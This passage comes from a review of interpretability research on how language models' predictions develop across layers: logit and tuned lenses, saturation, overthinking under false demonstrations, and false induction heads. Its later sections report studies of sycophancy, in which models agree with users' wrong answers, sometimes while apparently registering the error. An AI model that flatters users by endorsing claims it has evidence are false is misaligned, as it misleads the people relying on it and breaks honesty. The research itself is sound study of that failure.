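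Pythia-6.9B still answered an MMLU question with A, B, C or D when an early layer was patched, but answered "positive" or "negative" when a later layer was patched. The two-phase account predicts this switch. The other positions still hold the MMLU question, so after an early patch the remaining layers can use attention to retrieve the right set of options. After a late patch, the vector already favours the sentiment labels, and the remaining layers only select one of them.

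The test counts the model's actual outputs, so its result doesn't depend on the tuned lens being accurate and can be used to check the lens. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the first layer at which the permitted options fill the lens's top ranks (the top four for MMLU and the top two for SST). This layer matched the switch in the patching results for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. It did not match for Llama3-8B, where near misses such as "neutral" and lowercase option letters stayed in the top ranks and delayed the apparent transition.

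The patching results support the gathering phase more strongly than the choosing phase. When the patched run answers "positive", this shows that the patched vector had fixed the set of options, but the vector may also have contained the choice between them. Measuring how often the patched run gives the same answer as the original SST run would test this, but the published results report only which set the answer came from.

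### Saturation

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, introduced the term saturation for when the model's final prediction becomes the top-ranked token and stays there through the last layer. The layer where this happens is the saturation layer. They applied the unembedding directly to the residual streams of a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. In 2,000 examples per model, they found that MLPs before the last layer caused 1,579 saturation events in GPT-2 and 1,184 in the Wikipedia model, so the last layer often did not change the top-ranked token.

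They also examined how an MLP moves a token into first place. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Only the weight $m_i$ depends on the input; the vector $v_i$ is fixed. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream changes the logit of token $w$ by $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$, where $e_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding. In the kettle example, where the logits were 4, 2 and 1, a neuron that added 1 to the logit of "stove" and left the others unchanged would raise the probability of "stove" from 0.84 to 0.94.

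Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest MLP contributions in the layer where a token took first place for good or lost it. In GPT-2, the largest increase in a token's score averaged 8.5 for tokens taking first place for good and 4.0 for tokens losing it. The mean contribution to the losing tokens' scores was close to zero, at 0.1, so a token seems to lose the lead mainly because the MLP raises its rivals' scores rather than lowering its own. In the last few layers, however, some contributions strongly lowered the leading token's score. The study left out attention, which can also change the ranking.

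Many layers may remain after the top token has settled. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what those layers do. They extended the definition of saturation to lower-ranked tokens and applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. They considered only predictions whose top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top five tokens settled in order of rank, from first to fifth.

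The order is a tendency with many exceptions. For each prediction, they compared every pair of settled ranks and counted how many settled in the expected order ($C$) and how many did not ($D$), with ties counted in $D$:

$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The average in GPT2-XL was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs settled in strict order. The value was above zero for 67% of predictions. Shuffling the layers at random never produced an average as high. The same tendency appeared in an image classifier and, for the first three ranks, in a speech recogniser.

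Ordered saturation also appeared, more weakly, in a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, where the average was 0.082. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that it is built into the transformer architecture. They propose that a model performs a series of tasks, choosing the top token first and then the second. But a network with random weights has not learned to predict tokens, so its result suggests a simpler explanation. The highest scores in a large set tend to be further apart than those just below them, so small changes from later layers would alter fourth and fifth place more often than first, whether or not the model had separate tasks.

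When the top-ranked token is wrong, the second-ranked token is more likely to be right if it settled early. In GPT2-XL, it was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. Part of this gap could come from easier passages, in which both tokens settle early and are more often right.

### HyperLens and the growth of confidence

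Ranks are little guide to how probable the leading token is. Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) measured that directly in *HyperLens*, using some of the model's own layers as the readout instead of a trained map. With a "focal depth" of 5, HyperLens reads layer 10 of a 32-layer model by passing the vector through layers 28 to 32 and then through the unembedding, skipping layers 11 to 27. With a focal depth of zero, HyperLens is the logit lens. The paper defines confidence at a layer as the total probability of the top $K$ tokens, averaged over all the tokens in the model's reply.

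Lu and colleagues prove that this average should rise from layer to layer in the later part of the network, which they call the refinement layers. The proof uses the log-odds of the top $K$ tokens against the rest, $\bar{C}_l$, in place of the probability. For a reply of $T$ tokens,

$$\Pr\bigl(\bar{C}_{l+1} \le \bar{C}_l\bigr) \le \exp\left(-\frac{T\gamma^2}{2b^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \mu - \frac{\beta}{2}R^2$$

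The proof has three main assumptions. Each layer's update must, on average, point in a direction that raises the log-odds by at least $\mu$. No update may be longer than $R$, and the gains on individual tokens must stay within $b$ of their mean. The log-odds must also be a smooth function of the stream, with a slope that changes no faster than $\beta$. The quantity $\gamma$ is then the least that a layer adds on average. If $\gamma$ is a tenth of $b$, the bound is 0.61 for a reply of 100 tokens, which guarantees very little, but 0.00005 for 2,000 tokens.

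The theorem mostly restates its assumptions. If every layer raises the log-odds on average, the theorem adds only that the noise averages out over a long reply. The proof also needs $\gamma$ to be positive, which Lu and colleagues assume but don't measure. Belrose and colleagues did find that layers push predictions in the right direction, but most of each update pointed elsewhere, and the penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}R^2$ depends on the length of the whole update. In some models, confidence also falls in late layers, which doesn't fit the assumption.

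A second theorem puts the same bound on the chance that increasing the focal depth by one layer fails to raise measured confidence. The theorem assumes that late layers make helpful updates to vectors from much earlier in the network, although they never received such vectors in training. In the four models that Lu and colleagues plotted at several focal depths, confidence rose through the deeper layers and was higher at a focal depth of 5 than at 3 or 1. With a focal depth of 1, confidence began to climb at around layer 10 in Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, layer 20 in Qwen3-0.6B and layer 30 in Qwen2.5-3B. These models have between 28 and 36 layers, so the starting point varies from about a third of the depth to more than four fifths. Within each model, the starting point changed little across datasets.

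Lu and colleagues then add up how far confidence falls short of 1 at each layer from the start of the climb, $l_0$, onwards:

$$\Omega = \sum_{l \ge l_0} (1 - C_l)$$

If confidence at four successive layers is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, then $\Omega$ is 1.4. The paper calls $\Omega$ "cognitive effort". For Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. Hard tasks also had higher values in nearly all the other comparisons, across eight models and four subject areas. The differences were clearest in maths and code.

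The name is misleading, because the model runs every layer for every token regardless of $\Omega$. The measure records how long the readout stays uncertain, and includes any uncertainty left at the final layer. For each model, Lu and colleagues also chose the focal depth that gave the largest difference between easy and hard tasks, which favours HyperLens in their comparison with the logit lens.

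The mix of tokens in the reply also affects $\Omega$. After fine-tuning on narrow datasets, Llama3-8B's accuracy on easy maths problems fell from 52% to 24%, and so did its $\Omega$ fall. Lu and colleagues interpret this as "blind confidence", in which the model skips a necessary phase of uncertainty. But in Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning raised $\Omega$ on maths and code while accuracy fell, because its replies had become short strings of formulas without the predictable filler words that keep the average low. When they summed $\Omega$ over the whole reply instead, it fell sharply in every case, but a shorter reply automatically lowers the sum.

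### Gradual refinement or distinct stages

These studies describe prediction either as a gradual process, in which each layer adjusts the distribution a little, or as a series of distinct stages with abrupt changes between them. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises an earlier four-stage account, in which a model combines tokens into larger units, builds features, turns those features into candidate tokens, and finally suppresses irrelevant features.

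An average over prompts can't show whether predictions form gradually or suddenly. Suppose the probability of the token the model finally predicts jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 at a single layer in each of ten prompts, at layer 11 in one prompt, layer 12 in the next, and so on up to layer 20. The average would still rise gradually, by 0.08 per layer, from 0.10 at layer 10 to 0.90 at layer 20.

| Layer | Prompt that jumps at layer 12 | Prompt that jumps at layer 18 | Average of all ten |
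|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose confidence on each prompt jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 at a single layer $S$, which varies between prompts. The average confidence at layer $l$ is then $0.10 + 0.80 \times \Pr(S \le l)$. This average can rise steadily even though confidence on each prompt jumps, and its curve shows only how the jumps are distributed over the layers. HyperLens averages over all the tokens in a reply, so its smooth curves are compatible with either gradual rises or sudden jumps on individual tokens.

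Ranks can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a gradual change look sudden. If the logit of "stove" starts 4 below that of "table" and gains 1 on it at each of eight layers, the change is gradual, but "stove" still takes first place at one particular layer. Even the probability looks fairly abrupt. If these are the only two tokens, the probability of "stove" rises from 0.02 to 0.98 over the eight layers, and the middle two account for the rise from 0.27 to 0.73. A saturation layer therefore exists whether or not anything sudden happened there.

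The same difficulty affects an experiment that Lioubashevski and colleagues present as evidence against gradual refinement. They chose pairs of positions in the same text where GPT2-XL made the same final prediction but settled on it at very different depths. In one pair, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction saturated at layer 25 after "wanted" and layer 40 after "the". When they copied the output of layer 25 at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the", the prediction at "the" settled at layer 26. Across 200 pairs, vectors from the saturation layer or later often caused immediate saturation, while vectors from earlier layers almost never did. They compare this to flipping a switch. But a vector from the saturation layer already ranks the final prediction first, and the vector from the layer before it does not. Some of the abruptness therefore comes from how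 they chose the layers, and would appear even if the underlying scores changed smoothly.

Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence for an abrupt change. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank the four option letters against one another at every layer, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. They then looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most. Such a layer exists even when the rank improves smoothly, so the evidence for an abrupt change depends on the size of the change there. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, for three of their four models.

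| Model | Layer of largest change | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In Qwen3-4B, the average rank of the eventual answer went from 2.42, about what guessing would give, to 1.01. An average that close to 1 means almost every question had reached its final answer by the same layer. Gradual accumulation would not easily produce this, because clear-cut questions should settle earlier than close ones. The layer was also the same on all four datasets, and fine-tuning did not change it. But in Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-3.3-2B, a good part of the improvement came later, so "hard" describes them less well.

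An abrupt change at the answer position could occur after the model has already decided. The model may compare the options at other positions, with attention copying the chosen letter to the last position at layer 25. The jump could also be an artifact of the readout. The readout could likewise explain a difference between two models in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which checked whether the final token was among the logit lens's top three at each layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the match rate reached 40% in the middle layers and then rose steadily from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21. Kimi-Audio may form its predictions more suddenly, or its earlier layers may be harder for the logit lens to read.

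The patching results of Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem. They suggest at least one real division, between earlier layers, where the model can still replace the set of options, and later layers, where it can't. Within each of these ranges, the evidence is compatible with gradual change. There is much less evidence for sharp boundaries outside multiple-choice questions, because other prompts have no common set of answers for the model to gather.

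### Models that reason in writing

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately, and Gupta and colleagues leave newer reasoning models to future work. *MicroLens* (2026) examined a related case by prompting Gemma-3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers, to think step by step. In one example, the model had to identify the country of a landmark and then name its capital. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 27 with the logit lens. The landmark was not in the capital, so the model could not simply have named the landmark's city.

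As in the citrus example, the rank of "Canberra" shows that the word was available to the model, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence in the next token. After the model writes out its reasoning, the answer may already be in the text, and predicting it again can be little more than copying. Confidence measured at the final answer could then be high from the early layers, even if the question was difficult for the model.

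## When middle layers answer correctly and later layers follow a misleading prompt

On ordinary text, later layers mostly improve a model's prediction, but they can make it worse when the prompt is misleading. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples with false labels and used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. Predictions from the middle layers were often more accurate than the final ones, a pattern they call overthinking.

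### Prompts with false labels

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call demonstrations. Suppose a prompt asks a model to sort words into "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", and the demonstrations look like this:

| Word | Label in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| onions | sport | plant/vegetable |
| hockey | animal | sport |
| horse | plant/vegetable | animal |
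| garlic | sport | plant/vegetable |
| beet | (the model answers) | plant/vegetable |

Every label is false but consistent, with plants always labeled "sport" and animals always labeled "plant/vegetable". A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words should answer "plant/vegetable" for "beet", and one that follows the demonstrations should answer "sport". If the prompt merely confused the model, the model would sometimes answer "animal".

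Halawi and colleagues call these permuted labels. They also tested random labels, and prompts in which half the labels were correct and half permuted. They used a toy task like the one above and 14 text classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. The 11 models were GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, an instruction-tuned version of each, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama2-7B. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text.

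Halawi and colleagues mainly use calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a constant preference for one label. Language models often favour one label regardless of the input, and so can the logit lens at a given layer. If the median probability of "positive" over a balanced set of reviews is 0.70, calibrated accuracy counts a review that gets 0.65 as a prediction of "negative", because it falls below the median. With three labels, the cut-off is the value that two thirds of the inputs fall below. This correction has little to do with calibration in the usual sense, and it means that a layer can score well even when it doesn't give the correct label the highest probability. When Halawi and colleagues repeated the analysis of GPT-J with ordinary accuracy, results for the early layers were much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing, although overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

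With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's final accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The difference was 15 points with random labels and 12 with half-correct ones. On the datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 false demonstrations as at the start, so it was following the false pattern rather than just guessing.

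### Critical layers

In the first part of the network, accuracy developed similarly whether the labels were correct or false. After that, it kept rising with correct labels and fell with permuted or random ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the two accuracies separate the critical layers, and locate them where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama2-7B, which has 32, it happened between layers 13 and 17. As with saturation, this definition picks out a layer even if the change is gradual, but the layer hardly varied between datasets, which suggests a real transition.

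To measure how much the later layers contribute, they removed either everything after a chosen layer, only the attention after it, or only the MLPs after it. The table shows calibrated accuracy averaged over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure.

| Model (last layer kept intact) | Labels | Full model | Without later attention | Without later MLPs | Without later layers |
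|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (16 of 28) | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL (30 of 48) | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (32 of 44) | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

GPT-J shows the effect most clearly. Removing the layers after layer 16 raises its accuracy with permuted labels by 10.3 points, about 37% of the 28-point gap between its accuracy with permuted labels and with correct ones. Removing only the attention in those layers raises accuracy almost as much, while removing only the MLPs has almost no effect. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 points without its later layers and 4.1 without its later attention. GPT-NeoX-20B gains only 0.9 points, which is within one standard error.

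The layers that answer correctly are generally middle layers, though summaries of this work often call them "early." Layer 16 of GPT-J is more than halfway through the network, and in Llama2-7B the intermediate prediction that beat the final one on all 14 datasets came from layer 19 of 32. There are exceptions, such as Pythia-6.9B, where stopping at layer 5 of 32 improved results on 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy tasks).

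The table also shows that the false labels had an effect well before the cut-off. With the later layers removed, GPT-J is still 16 points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones, so more than half the gap exists by layer 16. Some of this difference may come from correct demonstrations helping rather than false ones hurting. With permuted labels, GPT-J's prediction at layer 16 is right on fewer than half the questions, and the remaining layers lower accuracy by another 10 points.

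The choice of layer also matters. The table uses layer 32 for GPT-NeoX-20B, but in another analysis in the same paper, stopping at layer 27 improved results on 14 of 16 tasks. The small gain in the table may therefore come from stopping too late. However, anyone who picks the best of several dozen layers after seeing the results will tend to find one that beats the last layer, even if only by chance. The wording of the prompt mattered too. In one set of tests on a sentiment dataset, accuracy with false labels rose and then fell for 10 of 15 prompt formats and showed no such pattern for four. With the remaining format, accuracy was poor whatever the labels.

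Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens, which let them include models on which the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, a dataset with three possible labels, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, then fell to about chance (0.33) at the final layer. So overthinking is not just an artefact of the logit lens, though even the highest peak was not far above chance. The peaks could also come partly from the tuned lens computing an answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

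The trajectories also look unusual when a prompt explicitly instructs the model to answer wrongly. Belrose and colleagues added such an instruction to multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B and tried to detect it from the log probabilities of the options at every layer, using detectors fitted only on normal prompts. The AUROC was at or close to 1 on five of nine tasks but much lower on the rest, including 0.73 on one set of easy science questions. A simpler detector that used the residual stream at a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks, so using the full trajectory added little to detection.

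### False induction heads

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work independently. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Llama 0" and "Llama" later appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "0" and makes "0" more likely to come next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar for inputs of the same class. At "beet", such a head would attend to the "sport" labels after "onions" and "garlic".

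They define a false induction head by three properties. It concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations, it favours labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one, and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. A prefix-matching score combines the first two:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention to the label of demonstration $i$, $c_i$ is the true class of that demonstration's input, $c$ is the true class of the new input, and $K$ is the number of labels. If a head at "beet" gives the two labels after "onions" and "garlic" a total attention of 0.5, and those after "hockey" and "horse" a total of 0.1, its score is 0.5 − 0.1/2 = 0.45. A head that attended to labels without regard to class would score close to zero on a balanced prompt.

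Scores were low in the first layers and rose around the critical layers. This fits a simple explanation of why the false labels take effect only partway through the network. The model has to compute each input's class before a head can attend to labels by class.

Halawi and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of the five GPT-J heads that scored highest on the toy task, about 1% of all its heads. On the 14 real datasets, this reduced the gap between permuted and correct labels by an average of 38.9% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect and sometimes widened the gap. The reduction averaged 31% with random labels and 15% with half-correct ones, and on a few datasets the gap grew. Because the heads were chosen using only the toy task, the improvement on real datasets is good evidence that the same heads contribute to the gap across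 tasks.

Removing all attention after layer 16 shrinks GPT-J's average gap from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40%. Removing only the five heads has nearly the same effect, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the figure for the five heads is an average of the reductions on individual datasets and the 40% is the reduction in the average gap.

For the third property, they applied the final normalisation and unembedding to each head's output separately, again on the toy task. The five heads raised the permuted label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads. The normalisation rescales a head's output as if it were the entire residual stream, so the 6.5 shows which label the heads promote but not how far they move the model's actual logits.

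Setting a head to zero, like setting a direction to zero, can give later layers an unnatural input. Halawi and colleagues suggest this as one reason their ablation did not close more of the gap. They also suggest that they may have missed some of the components involved.

### Whether the model "knows" the correct answer

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model given false demonstrations encodes the right answer but imitates the wrong ones in the prompt. Alternatively, the false demonstrations may redefine the task. Someone who reads that onions and garlic are "sport" might reasonably conclude that "sport" is the requested answer for "beet". On this view, the middle layers classify the word and the later layers infer which label the prompt requires, so the final answer is wrong only under the labels' usual meanings.

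Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, express this second view as a composition of two functions:

$$z = f(g(x))$$

The function $g$ classifies the input and $f$ relabels the result, so $g(\text{beet})$ is "plant/vegetable" and $f(\text{plant/vegetable})$ is "sport". Both interpretations predict that a middle layer will favour "plant/vegetable" and that later attention will replace it with "sport". Ablating the heads should bring back "plant/vegetable" whether they copy a falsehood or apply a relabelling rule. With correct demonstrations the relabelling rule changes nothing, so removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly, as the experiment found. The ablation therefore establishes that a few heads cause a good part of the wrong answers, and that enough information for the ordinary answer survives without them, but it can't show which interpretation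 is right.

Halawi and colleagues tried to rule out relabelling by replacing "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task with "A" and "B". If the model learned an arbitrary code from the prompt, the choice of label words should make no difference. But stopping at an intermediate layer gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the real words. This shows that the ordinary meaning of the labels affects the middle layers. It doesn't rule out the two-step version of relabelling, because a model can't classify a review as "A" in its first step if "A" gets its meaning only from the demonstrations.

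The two interpretations can be distinguished by testing answers that never appear in the prompt. A head that copies labels can only promote labels that appear in the prompt, while a model that infers a rule can apply it to something new. Ye and colleagues tested this with off-by-one addition. After demonstrations such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the model has to complete "3+3=" with 7 to follow the pattern. They excluded prompts in which the expected answer had already appeared. All six models they tested learned the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight demonstrations.

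In Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. One group registers the difference between the expected and printed sums at each answer in the demonstrations. A second group, which they call function induction heads, carries "+1" from those positions to the final equals sign. A third group, in the last two layers, appears to consolidate the result. Logit-lens scores for the ordinary and shifted answers began to differ from those on a normal addition prompt after layer 25.

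They then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the same heads on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the heads' outputs to zero had the same effect. In another test, they used prompts where the model only had to repeat a number, and added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to the residual stream. Together, the nine heads shifted the model's preference from the original number to the next one up, with different heads contributing different parts of the shift, such as promoting the next number or suppressing the original.

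As in the false-label experiment, late layers replace the ordinary answer, and removing a few heads restores it. But few people would say a model that answers 7 here is suppressing the truth, because the prompt makes 7 the sensible continuation. The same six heads also helped Gemma-2 with simple letter-shifting ciphers and with addition in base 8, where 60+16=76 as usual but 25+16=43. Ye and colleagues warn that deleting such heads to make models more truthful could damage useful abilities.

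The parallel is limited because Ye and colleagues did not show that the five heads in GPT-J infer rules, and those heads do appear to copy labels. With a small set of labels, however, heads can apply the relabelling rule by attending to the labels of similar inputs and copying them. The copying account therefore describes how the heads carry out the relabelling.

When the labels are random, accuracy still falls in the later layers, even though there is no rule to infer. Copying could explain this, but a model that correctly inferred that the labels were random should also become less accurate, because its best prediction would be an even split. Confidence might distinguish the two explanations. Inferring that the labels are random should leave the probabilities nearly even, while copying should favour whichever label followed similar inputs most often.

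The safer reading of the false-label experiments is that the middle layers contain usable evidence for the ordinary answer. Claiming that the model knows the truth and states something else would require showing that it represents its stated answer as false. Demonstrations are poorly suited to testing this because they leave unclear which answer counts as correct. A prompt containing a user's mistaken opinion about a factual question is a better test.

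### Mistaken opinions from users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models MMLU questions preceded by statements such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the four options at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For option $x$ with logit $l_x$, their decision score is:

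$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - \min_j l_j}{\max_j l_j - \min_j l_j}$$

The top option always scores 1 and the bottom option always scores 0, even if their logits are almost equal, so the score shows the order of the options better than confidence. Neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer began to score higher when the question included no opinion, and the user's answer did when it included one.

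The user's opinion seems to change which option the model selects at the point where it first selects one. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show the model reaching the truth and then overriding it. As Wang and colleagues point out, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer when the prompt included a user's opinion. The timing also suggests that the opinion affects the first selection, since Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that on ordinary multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B made its largest move towards its eventual answer at layer 18.

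Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with and without an opinion, which both raised and lowered how often the models agreed with the user. They did this at what they call the critical layer, where the output distributions for the two kinds of prompt differ most. In Llama this is layer 32, the last one, so the swap nearly amounts to exchanging the finished answers. The result confirms that the final vector determines the output but gives little evidence about where the user's influence begins.

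*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested wrong hints attributed to a board-certified physician and measured the layer from which the hinted answer's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct answer's. This was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, hints attributed to less authoritative sources did not make the wrong answer more probable than the correct one. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points, so the effect of authority probably depends on the model or on how the prompt presents it. The 2026 paper concludes that the hint has no measurable effect before these layers, but this holds only for effects that the logit lens can detect.

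Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier effect with activation patching. They used MMLU science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated an opinion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens put all four options near 25% up to layer 16, with or without the opinion. Chen and colleagues then copied the residual stream at the last position from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct option minus that of the user's option. The recovery at layer $l$ is:

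$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 3 without the opinion, −2 with it and 0.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.5. The layers after the patch can still attend to the user's statement. Recovery therefore shows that the opinion had already reached the last position by that layer and that later attention did not fully restore its effect.

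Recovery began to rise around layer 12. As a control, Chen and colleagues used prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. With these prompts, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion enters the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. The logit lens does not show the first step because the opinion is not yet in a form that the unembedding can decode.

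Different heads carry out the two steps. A group before layer 17 mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and linear probes could read the user's answer, but not the correct one, from their outputs. A later group retrieved whichever answer the model gave. Removing a few of the earlier heads eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy on plain questions, but in Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B the opinion was spread over more heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found the most predictive signal in a few middle-layer heads, which attended more to the user's disagreement just before the model revised its answer.

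This differs from GPT-J's overthinking, where the correct answer became more likely in the middle layers and less likely later. The difference may arise because a user's opinion states the answer directly, so an attention head could pick it up at an earlier layer, while a false demonstration only becomes useful after the model has classified its input.

When the user objected without proposing an alternative, as in "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found something closer to an override, in which a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted another. But the model had already stated the correct answer in the previous turn, so this differs from suppressing an answer that the middle layers have just worked out.

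*Not Just RLHF* (2026) describes a way to test whether social pressure weakens or replaces a model's evidence for the correct answer. The researchers train a linear probe to read the correct option from the residual stream on normal questions, then apply it to the same questions with social pressure added. If the probe's accuracy falls towards chance (25%), the pressure has weakened the evidence for the correct answer. If it falls below chance, the probe is systematically reading a wrong answer, which suggests the pressure has replaced that evidence.

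### Whether a model registers the user's error

A model that fails to promote the correct answer could still represent the user's claim as false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for such a representation in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and separately by how much it differed between correct and incorrect user opinions. The two lists shared 40% to 87% of their top-ranked heads, with a median of 67%.

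Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements only changed from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore reduce agreement with false opinions, whereas the heads that Chen and colleagues removed increase it. Pandey reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same accuracy on true-or-false judgements, so this result can't show that the model kept its ability to judge statements.

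Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's error and agree anyway. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model represents an answer as false and still gives it. But the head rankings are averages over many prompts, so by themselves they don't show that the error signal was present in the particular cases where a model agreed with a wrong user. A signal that the user is wrong also doesn't mean that the correct answer was ever the leading prediction, so Pandey's result is compatible with the flat logit-lens readings that Chen and colleagues obtained.

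Pandey also applied the logit lens to three models to see whether the signal peaked in the middle layers and then fell, as expected with overthinking. It did in Gemma-2-2B, where the peak exceeded the reference level by 127%, and in Mistral-7B, but Llama-3.1-70B showed no such excess. Halawi and colleagues had found no clear effect of size on overthinking, but the largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters. The three models Pandey tested come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference between them. Still, the Llama result is a reason not to assume that much larger models show the same pattern as GPT-J.

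## Neurons and directions that scale confidence near the output

A model's confidence in an answer can change even if the answer stays the same. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, do little except change that confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied how these neurons work.

### Large weights with little direct effect

Each last-layer MLP neuron adds a vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Earlier research on GPT-2 found that some of these neurons have little direct effect on the probabilities, even though their vectors are long. The unembedding converts each of these vectors into nearly the same number for every token, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1.

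To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compare a neuron's output vector $w$ with the row of the unembedding for each token, $e_t$, and calculate how much the cosine similarity varies across the vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{e_t \cdot w}{\|e_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

A neuron that promotes particular tokens has direct effects on the logits that vary widely across the vocabulary. Entropy neurons have very low variance in these effects but long output weight vectors. Because weight decay should have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing, Stolfo and colleagues inferred that the neurons must affect the output in some other way.

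### How a longer vector lowers confidence

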